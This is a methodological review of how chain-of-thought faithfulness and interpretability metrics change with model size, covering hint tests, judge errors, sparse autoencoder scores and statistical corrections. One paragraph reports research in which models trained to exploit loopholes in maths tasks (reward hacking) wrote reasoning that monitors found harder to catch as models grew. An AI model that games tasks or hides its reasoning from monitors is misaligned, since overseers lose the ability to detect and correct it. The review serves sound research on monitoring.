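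The choice of questions also matters in tests without hints. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) edited steps in models' reasoning and checked whether the answers changed to match. Larger models followed the edits more often on problems with at least four steps, which none of the models, up to 14 billion parameters, could solve without writing out their reasoning. Earlier studies found the opposite trend, which the paper attributes to their easier problems.

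### Incomplete explanations

Even with a perfect judge and identical questions, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is open to interpretation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought can mislead and that researchers shouldn't rely on them as explanations without further verification. Responding to an earlier version of that paper, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many influences at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out, so it can omit the hint without the rest being false.

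To test this, they sampled 128 chains of thought for each question with a hint. If *n* of these lead to the suggested answer and *c* of the *n* mention the hint, then

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

This is the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen chains mentions the hint, averaged over questions. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the score for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the scores for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, the score barely rose for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many missing mentions of the professor reflect incompleteness.

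Faithful@*k* can never fall as *k* grows, so a rising curve is weak evidence. When Gemma wrote a single chain per question, it mentioned the professor in about 19% of switched cases and the metadata in about 0.5%. If each chain independently had these probabilities, the scores at *k* = 16 would be 0.97 for the professor and 0.08 for the metadata. Random variation between chains would therefore also produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of longer explanations, because the researchers considered forcing longer text unreliable and drew more samples instead.

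The metric also exaggerates small differences between models. Two models that mention the hint in 2% and 10% of chains would score 0.28 and 0.81 at *k* = 16. A monitor that reads one chain per answer would still miss the hint at least 90% of the time with either model.

Their other evidence is stronger. They took chains of thought that the models had written after seeing a hint, but without mentioning it, and gave them to the models with the original question and no hint. When the hint had been the professor's opinion, the suggested answer became more likely for these three models on all three question sets. The text therefore carried some of the hint's influence and wasn't just a justification added afterwards. This is evidence that the models relied on the text, not that the text was faithful, since a chain that invents arguments for the professor's answer would also pass this test.

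### Separating faithfulness from verbosity

An explanation that mentions everything isn't always faithful. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model could get a perfect mention rate by repeating the whole question in every explanation. This is a mild concern for reasoning models, because Chua and Evans found that their chains of thought were often two to five times as long as those of other models.

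Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions. They recorded whether each word changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, which gives one mention rate for words that changed the answer and another for words that didn't. Suppose model A mentions 60% of the words that changed its answer and 20% of the others, while model B mentions 80% and 60%. B mentions more words in both groups, but a mention by B is weaker evidence that the word changed its answer.

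One of their metrics, the phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an inserted word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. It gives no credit for mentioning every word, but it tends to favour short explanations when few insertions change the answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so the correlation depended mostly on whether explanations left out words that had no effect.

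Their second metric, F-AUROC, avoids this by asking each model for explanations of five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they plot the two mention rates against each other. They then measure the area under the outer boundary of the points, which can range from 0.5 to 1. With only one length each, model A would score 0.70 and model B 0.60.

Across 75 models from 13 families, larger models were generally more faithful within each family, and every metric rose with accuracy on the questions. This is better evidence for a real trend than a rise in the plain mention rate would be, because a model can't raise its F-AUROC just by writing more. The result doesn't contradict the finding of Lanham and colleagues, which concerned reliance.

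The trend still has other possible explanations. The questions involve everyday common sense, where a good model's reasons often match the reasons people find plausible. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might score higher because they imitate human explanations well, and that the result may not carry over to cases where a model conceals its reasons. Their judge only checks whether the explanation contains the word, so it misses synonyms and counts a remark that the word is irrelevant as a mention. Different words also change different models' answers, so the filter can still affect the comparison.

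### How strong the judge is

A language model used as a judge makes mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against their own labels for 100 switched cases, then tried GPT-4o on the same cases. The counts below follow from the error rates they report.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Real mentions found | False mentions | Measured mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
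| Human labels | – | 16 | 0 | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 5 | 9 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 4 | 1 | 5% |

GPT-4o agreed with the humans more often but gave a much worse estimate of the mention rate. The errors of gpt-oss-20b happened to cancel out, and they might not do so for another model. Overall agreement is therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge. Researchers need to know the share of real mentions it finds, *s*, and the share of other cases it wrongly accepts, *f*. They can then estimate the true rate:

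true rate = (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

If *s*, the share of real mentions that the judge finds, changes with model size, the measured rate can show a trend even when the true rate is constant. Suppose two models each mention the hint in 50% of cases, and the judge wrongly counts a mention in 5% of the rest. If the judge finds 90% of the small model's mentions but only 70% of the large model's, because they are harder to spot in longer text, the measured rates are 47.5% and 37.5%.

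Research on monitoring has found that how much cheating is caught depends on both the monitor and the model it reads. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to read the reasoning of eight models trained to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger monitors caught more cheating, although the 72-billion model did little better than the 14-billion one. Cheating by stronger models was harder to catch, which the paper attributes to their more convincing reasoning. A study with one fixed monitor would report that reasoning becomes less informative as models grow, but part of that decline could come from the narrowing gap in ability between the monitor and the models it reads.

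Whether this is an error depends on what the measurement is for. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even readable and faithful reasoning is useful for monitoring only if a monitor can use it to catch dangerous behaviour. For a developer with a particular monitor, a decline in detection is a real problem whatever its cause, but it is misleading to present it as a decline in the models' honesty. The same applies to the method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to rate whether a chain of thought is readable and contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Any capable model can do the rating, so comparisons across model sizes need the same rater throughout.

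### Reporting a trend from a hint test

1. Run every question at least twice without the hint to find out how often the answer moves to the suggested option by chance. Report this rate, the number of switched answers and the mention rate for every model size.
2. Compare models on the same questions. One option is to keep only those on which the hint moved every model, if enough remain. Another is to group questions by difficulty and type of hint, then give each group the same weight at every size. Difficulty should come from a source outside the models under test, such as human scores.
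3. Have people label a random sample of cases from both the smallest and the largest model, and estimate the judge's two error rates for each. A hundred cases may include only a handful of mentions, as in Zaman and Srivastava's sample, so several hundred are safer.
4. Score all the cases with at least two judges, one that looks for any mention and one that looks for stated dependence, and plot both trends. Young recommends this and asks researchers to publish the judge's full instructions. Sonnet's verdicts on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99, so expense is rarely a good reason to use only one judge.
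5. Give the judge the whole chain of thought, and include cases where the hint didn't change the answer. If larger models mention hints more often in those cases too, at least part of the trend is verbosity.
6. Repeat the scoring with a stronger judge. If a decline with model size shrinks, the first judge was probably missing acknowledgements in the larger models' text.

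## Checking that scores have the same range and meaning at every size

The final check is whether a given score means the same thing on a small model as on a large one. For some metrics, the highest and lowest possible scores differ between models. Other metrics compare a model with a damaged version of itself, and the damage may grow with model size. Either problem can produce a trend even when the prompts, the judge and the test cases stay the same.

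### When each model has its own range

An input attribution gives each word in a prompt a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. To test one, researchers mask the words one at a time, starting with the word it ranks highest, and record how far the output has fallen after each step. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a model *f* and a text *x* of *N* words,

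AOPC = average over *i* = 1 to *N* of [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the *i* highest-ranked words masked)]

A high score suggests that the attribution found the words that matter, but Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that the range of possible scores depends on how the model uses its input. They give the example of two simple models that each add up the contributions of four words, so the correct attribution is obvious.

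| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the four words | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Total fall after each step, best order | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Highest possible AOPC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Lowest possible AOPC | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A perfect attribution scores lower on model A because that model relies on more words. If an attribution for model B wrongly ranks the word worth 0.2 above the word worth 0.7, the falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The AOPC is then 0.775, which is still higher than the perfect attribution's score on model A.

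Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score to the model's own range:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The perfect attribution for model A now scores 1, and the flawed one for model B scores 0.77.

The range also depends on how a model combines words. In another of their examples, one model needs only one word from each of two pairs, while another needs both. The best possible attribution for the first model scores 0.60, which is lower than the 0.65 scored by the worst possible attribution for the second.

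The highest possible score also differs between real models. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT one. On five datasets of longer texts, the rank correlation between the models' AOPC scores before and after normalisation ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. At 0.25, about three in eight pairs of models swapped places. Normalisation hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods within each model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared unnormalised scores across models.

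They compared architectures, not sizes within a model series, so their results don't show whether the limits change with size. But if larger models based their answers on more words, their attributions would look less faithful for the same reason as model A's.

The normalised score fixes the ends of the scale but not the score expected by chance. Masking words in random order gives an average of 0.5 for any model that only adds up its words' contributions. For the two models with paired words, the average is 0.33 when one word is enough and 0.67 when both are necessary. The ends of the scale are also hard to find. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps only the most promising orders at each step. Keeping five orders was enough for most datasets, but one needed 1,000. If larger models needed a wider search and researchers kept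 the same setting, the estimated range would be too narrow for those models.

### Comparing a reconstruction with a broken model

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes an activation vector using a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from them. Researchers hope that the features correspond to recognisable concepts. To test how much information the autoencoder keeps, they put the rebuilt vectors back into the model and measure its loss on ordinary text. They usually report the loss recovered:

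loss recovered = (deletion loss − loss with rebuilt vectors) / (deletion loss − normal loss)

The deletion loss is the model's loss when every component of the vector is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than deletion scores 0. The invented example below shows how this score can hide damage.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal loss | 3.0 | 2.0 |
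| Loss with rebuilt vectors | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Deletion loss | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Loss recovered | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The autoencoder raises the loss by 0.3 in the large model and 0.2 in the small one, but it gets a better score on the large model because deletion is much more harmful to that model.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, which uses deleting the activations as the baseline. But when its reconstructions replaced the activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues recommend reporting the compute figure, because deleting the activations does so much harm that even a very poor reconstruction can score high on the usual measure.

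The conversion uses the curve that relates language models' loss to their training compute. Suppose loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. If the rebuilt vectors raise a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.2, an increase of 10%, the equivalent compute is 1.1 to the power −20, or 15% of the original. The same increase of 0.2 in a weaker model with a loss of 4.0 gives 38%. This difference is meaningful, since improving a better model further takes more compute, but a constant rise in loss across model sizes would still appear as a trend in equivalent compute, so it is best to report the rise in loss as well.

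Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features. If a study uses one autoencoder size throughout, the activations of larger models could seem harder to reconstruct only because the autoencoders are too small for them.

Deletion is still a common reference point. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) all use it for loss recovered. The last two also measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move, but they divide this by the movement that deletion causes, so the same problem remains.

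*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activations with their average instead of zeros, arguing that zeros put a model in a state it never normally encounters and exaggerate the effect of deletion. It also reports the rise in loss itself. Using the average is a stricter test but doesn't give models a common scale. If using the average reduced the deletion loss to 5.0 for both models in the table, both would score 0.90 despite different amounts of damage.

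### Automated explanation scores

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score explanations of individual neurons without human raters. One language model, the explainer, is given passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another, the simulator, uses only this description to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on each token in a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The paper used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

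*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), reports that scores fell sharply as the explained model got larger and rose slowly as the explainer got larger. A better simulator also predicted activations more accurately. OpenAI suggests that explanations may work poorly for larger models because later layers are harder to explain. The drop in scores may be a real change in the models, but it is a change in how well a particular explainer can describe single neurons in a short phrase.

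The neuron may also be the wrong unit to explain, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In one layer, neurons scored 0.147 on average, while directions that the researchers had optimised for the score averaged 0.718. Optimising the directions biases the comparison in their favour, but the result still shows that a layer with poorly explained neurons can contain structure that the same method explains well.

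A different score can show the opposite trend. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) asks a language model to use a neuron's description to pick out the passages that activate it. Half of the 20 passages activate it, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary dense models used for comparison scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667 as width increased. These are accuracies on 100 neurons per model, so they can't be compared directly with Bills and colleagues' correlations, where guessing gives about zero. The models also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

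Descriptions can score well while being too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Bills and colleagues' method gave a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop". Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even in the GPT-2 XL explanations with the most confident scores.

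Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether explanation scores depend on whether the language model has been trained. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in a text. In many settings, the AUROCs for the random models were close to those for the trained ones.

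A random model can score well because it still gives each token a consistent vector. In one untrained model, a feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant coaches or shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe but doesn't reflect anything the model has learned. When the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to about chance. The average score also doesn't reflect that features of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

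AUROC rose with model size for both the trained and the random models, so a rise by itself is not evidence that larger models learn more interpretable features. Heap and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from the size of the autoencoders. They gave each autoencoder 64 features per component of the activation vector, so the number of features grew from about 33,000 for the smallest model to about 262,000 for the largest. With more features, each one can be more specific and easier to recognise.

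They also report that random models scored relatively poorly at small sizes and came closer to the trained ones at large sizes, so the trained models' lead shrinks even as their scores rise. Part of the shrinking lead may be a ceiling effect. Still, reporting only one of these trends would misrepresent how interpretability changes with size.

### Parts that the model can replace

Researchers often measure how important part of a model is by removing it (ablation) and recording how much the output changes. This understates the part's normal effect if later layers compensate for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers while a model was recalling facts and found that another layer compensated. This self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach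 it to cope with missing parts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. They compared each head's direct effect on the model's output with the change after ablating the head by replacing its activity with activity from another text. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the next token's score, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.5. The rest of the model has made up for the other 1.5, so an ablation study would measure only a quarter of the head's direct contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

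Larger models usually have more layers, so they may have more ways to compensate for an ablated part. If self-repair increased from 25% to 75% with model size, the measured importance of a head that always adds 2.0 would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. No study seems to have measured how self-repair changes with size within a model series. Ablation still shows whether a model can work without a part, but a decline in ablation effects with size doesn't show that individual parts contribute less in normal use.

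### Do recent scaling studies have fixed reference points?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that interpretability improves with scale in models designed to be interpretable. Their models pass each prediction through a module with more than 33,000 labelled concepts and a larger set of unlabelled concepts that the model learns by itself. A residual carries whatever the concepts miss. All four interpretability metrics improved across three orders of magnitude of training compute. The researchers then used these trends to predict the scores of Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

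| Metric | Possible range | Predicted from compute | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0 upwards | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 0 upwards | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0 to 1 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Known concept alignment has the clearest reference points. A language model rates how well the tokens most closely linked to each concept match that concept's label, and the set of concepts is the same at every size.

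Concept loss measures errors in predicting which concepts are present in a passage. It also uses the same concepts at every size, so its trend is easier to interpret than its absolute value. Nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one passage, so even a useless module can have a very low loss. If passages had seven labels on average, a module that didn't use the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.002.

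Concept contribution is the share of the output that comes from concepts rather than from the residual. It includes unlabelled concepts, so a model could score close to 1 without using any concept that a person could name. It also counts positive and negative contributions alike. If labelled concepts add 10 to a token's score, unlabelled ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 95%, even though the concepts cancel out.

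Independence loss is the hardest to compare across sizes. It is meant to show whether labelled and unlabelled concepts carry separate information, but it is based on covariances, which depend on the size of the activations. Halving all the activations would divide the loss by 16 without making the two sets any more independent, so a fall with model size could come from smaller activations. By the paper's formula, two unrelated sets would also score roughly the product of their average variances, not zero. Predictions for this metric also vary with the fit used. Steerling-8B did better than the compute fit predicted, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second fit that used parameters and training tokens separately.

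The concept module makes up about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the module's large share makes the smallest models worse at predicting text. It may also affect those models' interpretability scores. Guide Labs' summary of the work, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), says the result goes against the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. But the metrics require a concept module, so they can't be used to test that expectation on ordinary language models, which lack one.

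The reference point for human ratings can also vary between models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in a vision model. Participants then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Across nine models, larger scale did not make the units easier to understand.

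Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of those models but replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Guessing should have given 50% accuracy, but participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Apparently, they could use the weakly activating images to rule out one answer.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is further above its baseline. But if elimination helps only on questions that participants would otherwise miss, one should also divide each difference by the gap between the baseline and 100%, as in the background section's worked example. Both models then score about 0.57, so the control casts doubt on the original ranking but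 doesn't establish the opposite one. It also makes the flat trend across the nine models less certain, because the other seven may have different baselines.

In Colin and colleagues' own test, participants click where they think a feature responds in a new image, instead of choosing between two images. A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, but the average score for random clicks depends on *q*, the share of the image with below-average activation. By their formula it is 0.75 − 0.5*q*, which is 0.50 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.35 when *q* is 0.8. Random clicking therefore scores lower on more localised features, so it probably doesn't explain their finding that models with such features are easier to interpret.

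The study included only one pair of models that differed mainly in size. The larger model had a better click score (86 out of 100, compared with 80.3), and people agreed more often on what its features meant. The descriptions matched the images about equally well for both models. The larger model's autoencoder also had twice as many features, so this pair provides little evidence about scaling.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

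1. For every model size, find the best possible score, the worst possible score and the score for chance. Measure them if the formula doesn't give them. For AOPC, this means searching for both limits and also masking words in random order.
2. If the score is a ratio, plot its parts separately. For loss recovered, these are the normal loss, the loss with rebuilt vectors and the deletion loss. If only the deletion loss changes, the trend comes from the reference point.
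3. Repeat the measurement with another reasonable reference point, such as average activations instead of zeros. If the direction changes, report both results.
4. Use the same explainer and simulator for every model, and run the whole procedure on copies with random weights. Try both a fixed number of autoencoder features and a number that grows with width.
5. For ablations, report each part's direct effect next to the change after its removal. The gap between them shows how much self-repair there is at each size.
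6. If it is unclear whether to subtract the chance level or also divide by the room left above it, calculate the trend both ways.

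## Deciding what a corrected trend shows

After the checks, a researcher has the original trend and one or more corrected versions, and the trends may differ. A corrected version isn't necessarily better, because a correction can remove a real change in the models, leave part of a false trend in place, or add enough noise to hide a real one.

### Corrections that remove the finding

Suppose a measure of reliance on the chain of thought falls as models grow, and the fall disappears when the researchers adjust for accuracy. What this means depends on how accuracy affects the score:

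- Accuracy as a confounder: size → accuracy → score
- Accuracy as a mediator: size → accuracy → reliance → score

In the first case, accuracy changes the score without changing reliance, for example by making two answers agree more often. Adjusting for accuracy is then correct. In the second case, accuracy changes reliance itself, and adjusting for it deletes the finding. (This is a loose use of "confounder". Strictly, a confounder causes both of the things being compared, and accuracy doesn't cause size.)

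Suppose each tenfold increase in model size raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, and each of those points lowers the score by 0.01. The score then falls by 0.20 per tenfold increase, and models of equal accuracy have equal scores. This fall could come entirely from the way the score depends on accuracy, with no change in how much the models rely on their reasoning, or it could reflect a real drop of 0.20 in that reliance. The data are identical either way, so regression cannot distinguish them. Researchers need other evidence, such as simulated answers in which reasoning plays no part, to see how much the score changes with accuracy alone.

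Accuracy may also have both effects at once. If both lower the score, the original slope overstates the fall in reliance and the adjusted slope understates it, so a study should report the two slopes as upper and lower bounds on the fall.

Epidemiologists call this problem overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate or reverse an effect, although many expect it only to shrink one. In the paper's simulated example, women with more education have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. After adjusting for smoking, the difference is 13 points. Education lowers the risk in the simulation by reducing smoking but raises it in other ways, and the adjustment removes only the protective effect. An adjusted estimate moves towards zero if the mediated effect has the same sign as the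 remaining effects, and is exactly zero if the whole effect runs through the mediator.

Something similar could happen with reliance. Larger models may need their reasoning less, but they may also more consistently follow the steps they write. Adjusting for unaided accuracy would remove the first effect and leave a steeper rise in reliance than users of these models would see.

These rules hold for differences between rates if the exposure and the mediator don't interact. They can fail for odds ratios from logistic regression, which researchers often use to analyze right and wrong answers. Adjusting for a variable can change an odds ratio even if the variable is neither a confounder nor a mediator.

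### Corrections that remove too little

A correction can also fail because researchers measured accuracy imprecisely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with these ratings, 92% of the runs showed a statistically significant link between ice-cream sales and drowning.

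More data makes this worse because it gives a more precise estimate of the leftover association. In another of their examples, with 30,000 observations and modest correlations, the false-positive rate was meant to be 5% but was 25% at a reliability of 0.8 and 76% at 0.4.

Accuracy on a few hundred questions is a similarly imperfect measure of how well a model can do a task, and accuracy on a different benchmark is a worse one. A trend that remains after adjusting for accuracy may therefore still come from differences in ability. Researchers can estimate how reliable the accuracy measure is by comparing scores on two halves of the questions, then use a statistical model that accounts for the measurement error. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models for this purpose.

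### Matching models, tasks and checkpoints

Comparing equally accurate models avoids assuming a formula for how accuracy affects the score. The mediator problem remains, though, because this comparison also removes any part of the trend that scale produces by changing accuracy.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* includes such a comparison. Its models track four lettered boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. In the test, one arrangement is replaced with a wrong one, and the score is the share of runs in which the model continues correctly from the wrong arrangement. For base Qwen3 models, this share rose from 16% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97% at 14 billion. Across all 25 models, it correlated at 0.99 with the share of unedited runs that were correct up to the same step. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model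 with 4 billion were about equally capable by this second measure, and both followed 85% of the edits. On the paper's account, size increases reliance by increasing capability.

To see whether size matters beyond this, the paper then counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 most capable models, the larger ones still followed more edits, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But to follow an edit, a model must also get the remaining swaps right, which this control doesn't check. Of the smallest base model's edited runs, 16% followed the edit, 4% returned to the true arrangement and 77% ended in some other wrong one. Counting only runs that either followed the edit or returned to the true arrangement, this model followed the edit about 80% of the time and the largest model almost always did. The rise with size remains, but it is much smaller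 than the rise from 16% to 97% when all edited runs are counted.

Researchers can also match tasks on difficulty. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems a model had answered correctly, changed one step in its reasoning, and had it continue from there. The table shows how often the change led the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to a wrong answer.

| Change to the reasoning | School word problems (easy) | Multi-step arithmetic (hard) |
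|---|---|---|
| Different number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The harder task gives a higher rate in both rows when the kind of change is held fixed. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation across all their tasks to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of change. The hard arithmetic is a large exception, because the kind of change made a difference of 46 points there.

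These results support giving larger models harder problems, but Jia and Mu warn that difficulty measured by accuracy depends on both the task and the model's competence. Their results also show that matching accuracy may not be enough for a fair comparison. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, got 55% of the school word problems right, and Gemma 2 got 58% of a set of hard reasoning tasks right. Changed steps led to wrong answers 12% of the time for Llama and 41% for Gemma, although the two sets also received different kinds of changes.

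Comparing checkpoints from one model's training worked well for probes of true and false statements, but it requires a model that can do the task. In the box-swapping study, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was correct up to the edited step in at most 1.4% of runs, even as its training text grew twelvefold. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 20% in its final release, below the 50% the study required. That release had also received extra training rich in mathematics, so the improvement can't be attributed to the amount of text alone. An easier version of the task might have made the comparison possible.

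### Testing a metric on known answers

All of these designs assume that the metric responds to faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test this assumption with explanations whose faithfulness they control. They give one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a lawyer and another the false fact that she is a researcher. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, Rihanna is a lawyer" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

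A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks this way, covering fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. In the main experiments, they edited the models' knowledge by putting the new fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves instead of using the models' own.

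The best metric was filler tokens, which replaces the explanation with dots and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. Its diagnosticity ranged from 0.56 to 0.89 across the four tasks and two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. No other metric did better than chance on the multi-step task for Qwen2.5. The metric that adds mistakes to the explanation did better than chance in some cases and worse in others.

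Metrics that record only whether the answer changes did much worse than those that record how far its probability falls. On fact-checking with Qwen2.5, the filler-token test scored 0.83 with probabilities and 0.50 without them, and the test that truncates the explanation scored 0.76 and 0.50. The same-answer rate also records only whether the answer changes, so these results are a reason to treat it cautiously.

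Diagnosticity also depended on the model. The metric CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words drive the answer and the explanation. When applied to chains of thought on analogies, its diagnosticity was 0.32 for Qwen2.5 and 0.94 for Gemma 2. This difference may come more from the edits than from the metric, because the edits often failed on this task. The models gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one less than half the time.

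An appendix repeats the test on three sizes of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

| Metric and task | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens, fact-checking | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Filler tokens, analogies | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Filler tokens, counting | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Filler tokens, multi-step reasoning | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Added mistakes, fact-checking | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
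| Added mistakes, counting | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

A metric validated at one size may therefore fail at another. On the counting task, the filler tokens metric separates faithful from unfaithful explanations much better at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. A study using this metric could find a trend even if the share of faithful explanations were the same in both models. Researchers need to run the known-answer test and check the edits at every size in the plot. The edits need checking because Zaman and Srivastava found signs that they work better on larger models.

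The benchmark doesn't show that any of the metrics works well in ordinary use. When Qwen2.5 wrote its own explanations, the filler tokens metric scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks. Some of those explanations never mentioned the edited fact, so this may not have been a fair test of the metric. The method also can't evaluate metrics that require the model to write a new explanation, such as tests that insert words into the question.

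### How many sizes a trend needs

With too few models, a trend can appear by chance even if the metric is valid and the correction is perfect. If size has no effect and every order of the scores is equally likely, the scores of three sizes will fall in a predicted order 1 time in 6, those of four sizes 1 time in 24, and those of seven sizes 1 time in 5,040. These probabilities double if the researcher would have accepted a trend in either direction. The chance of finding at least one trend also grows with the number of attempts. With three sizes and ten unrelated metrics, at least one metric will produce the predicted order 84% of the time.

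More test questions don't solve this problem, since something else about a model's training may have raised its score.

Small samples also make it easy to miss a trend. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) compares two measures of how copies of one model behave when they debate each other. Across seven model families, the measures had a rank correlation of 0.89 (p = 0.012). After the study controlled for the models' initial accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.77, with an exact p-value of 0.088 computed from all 5,040 possible orders. The result was no longer significant, but most of the correlation remained. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a nearly perfect one.

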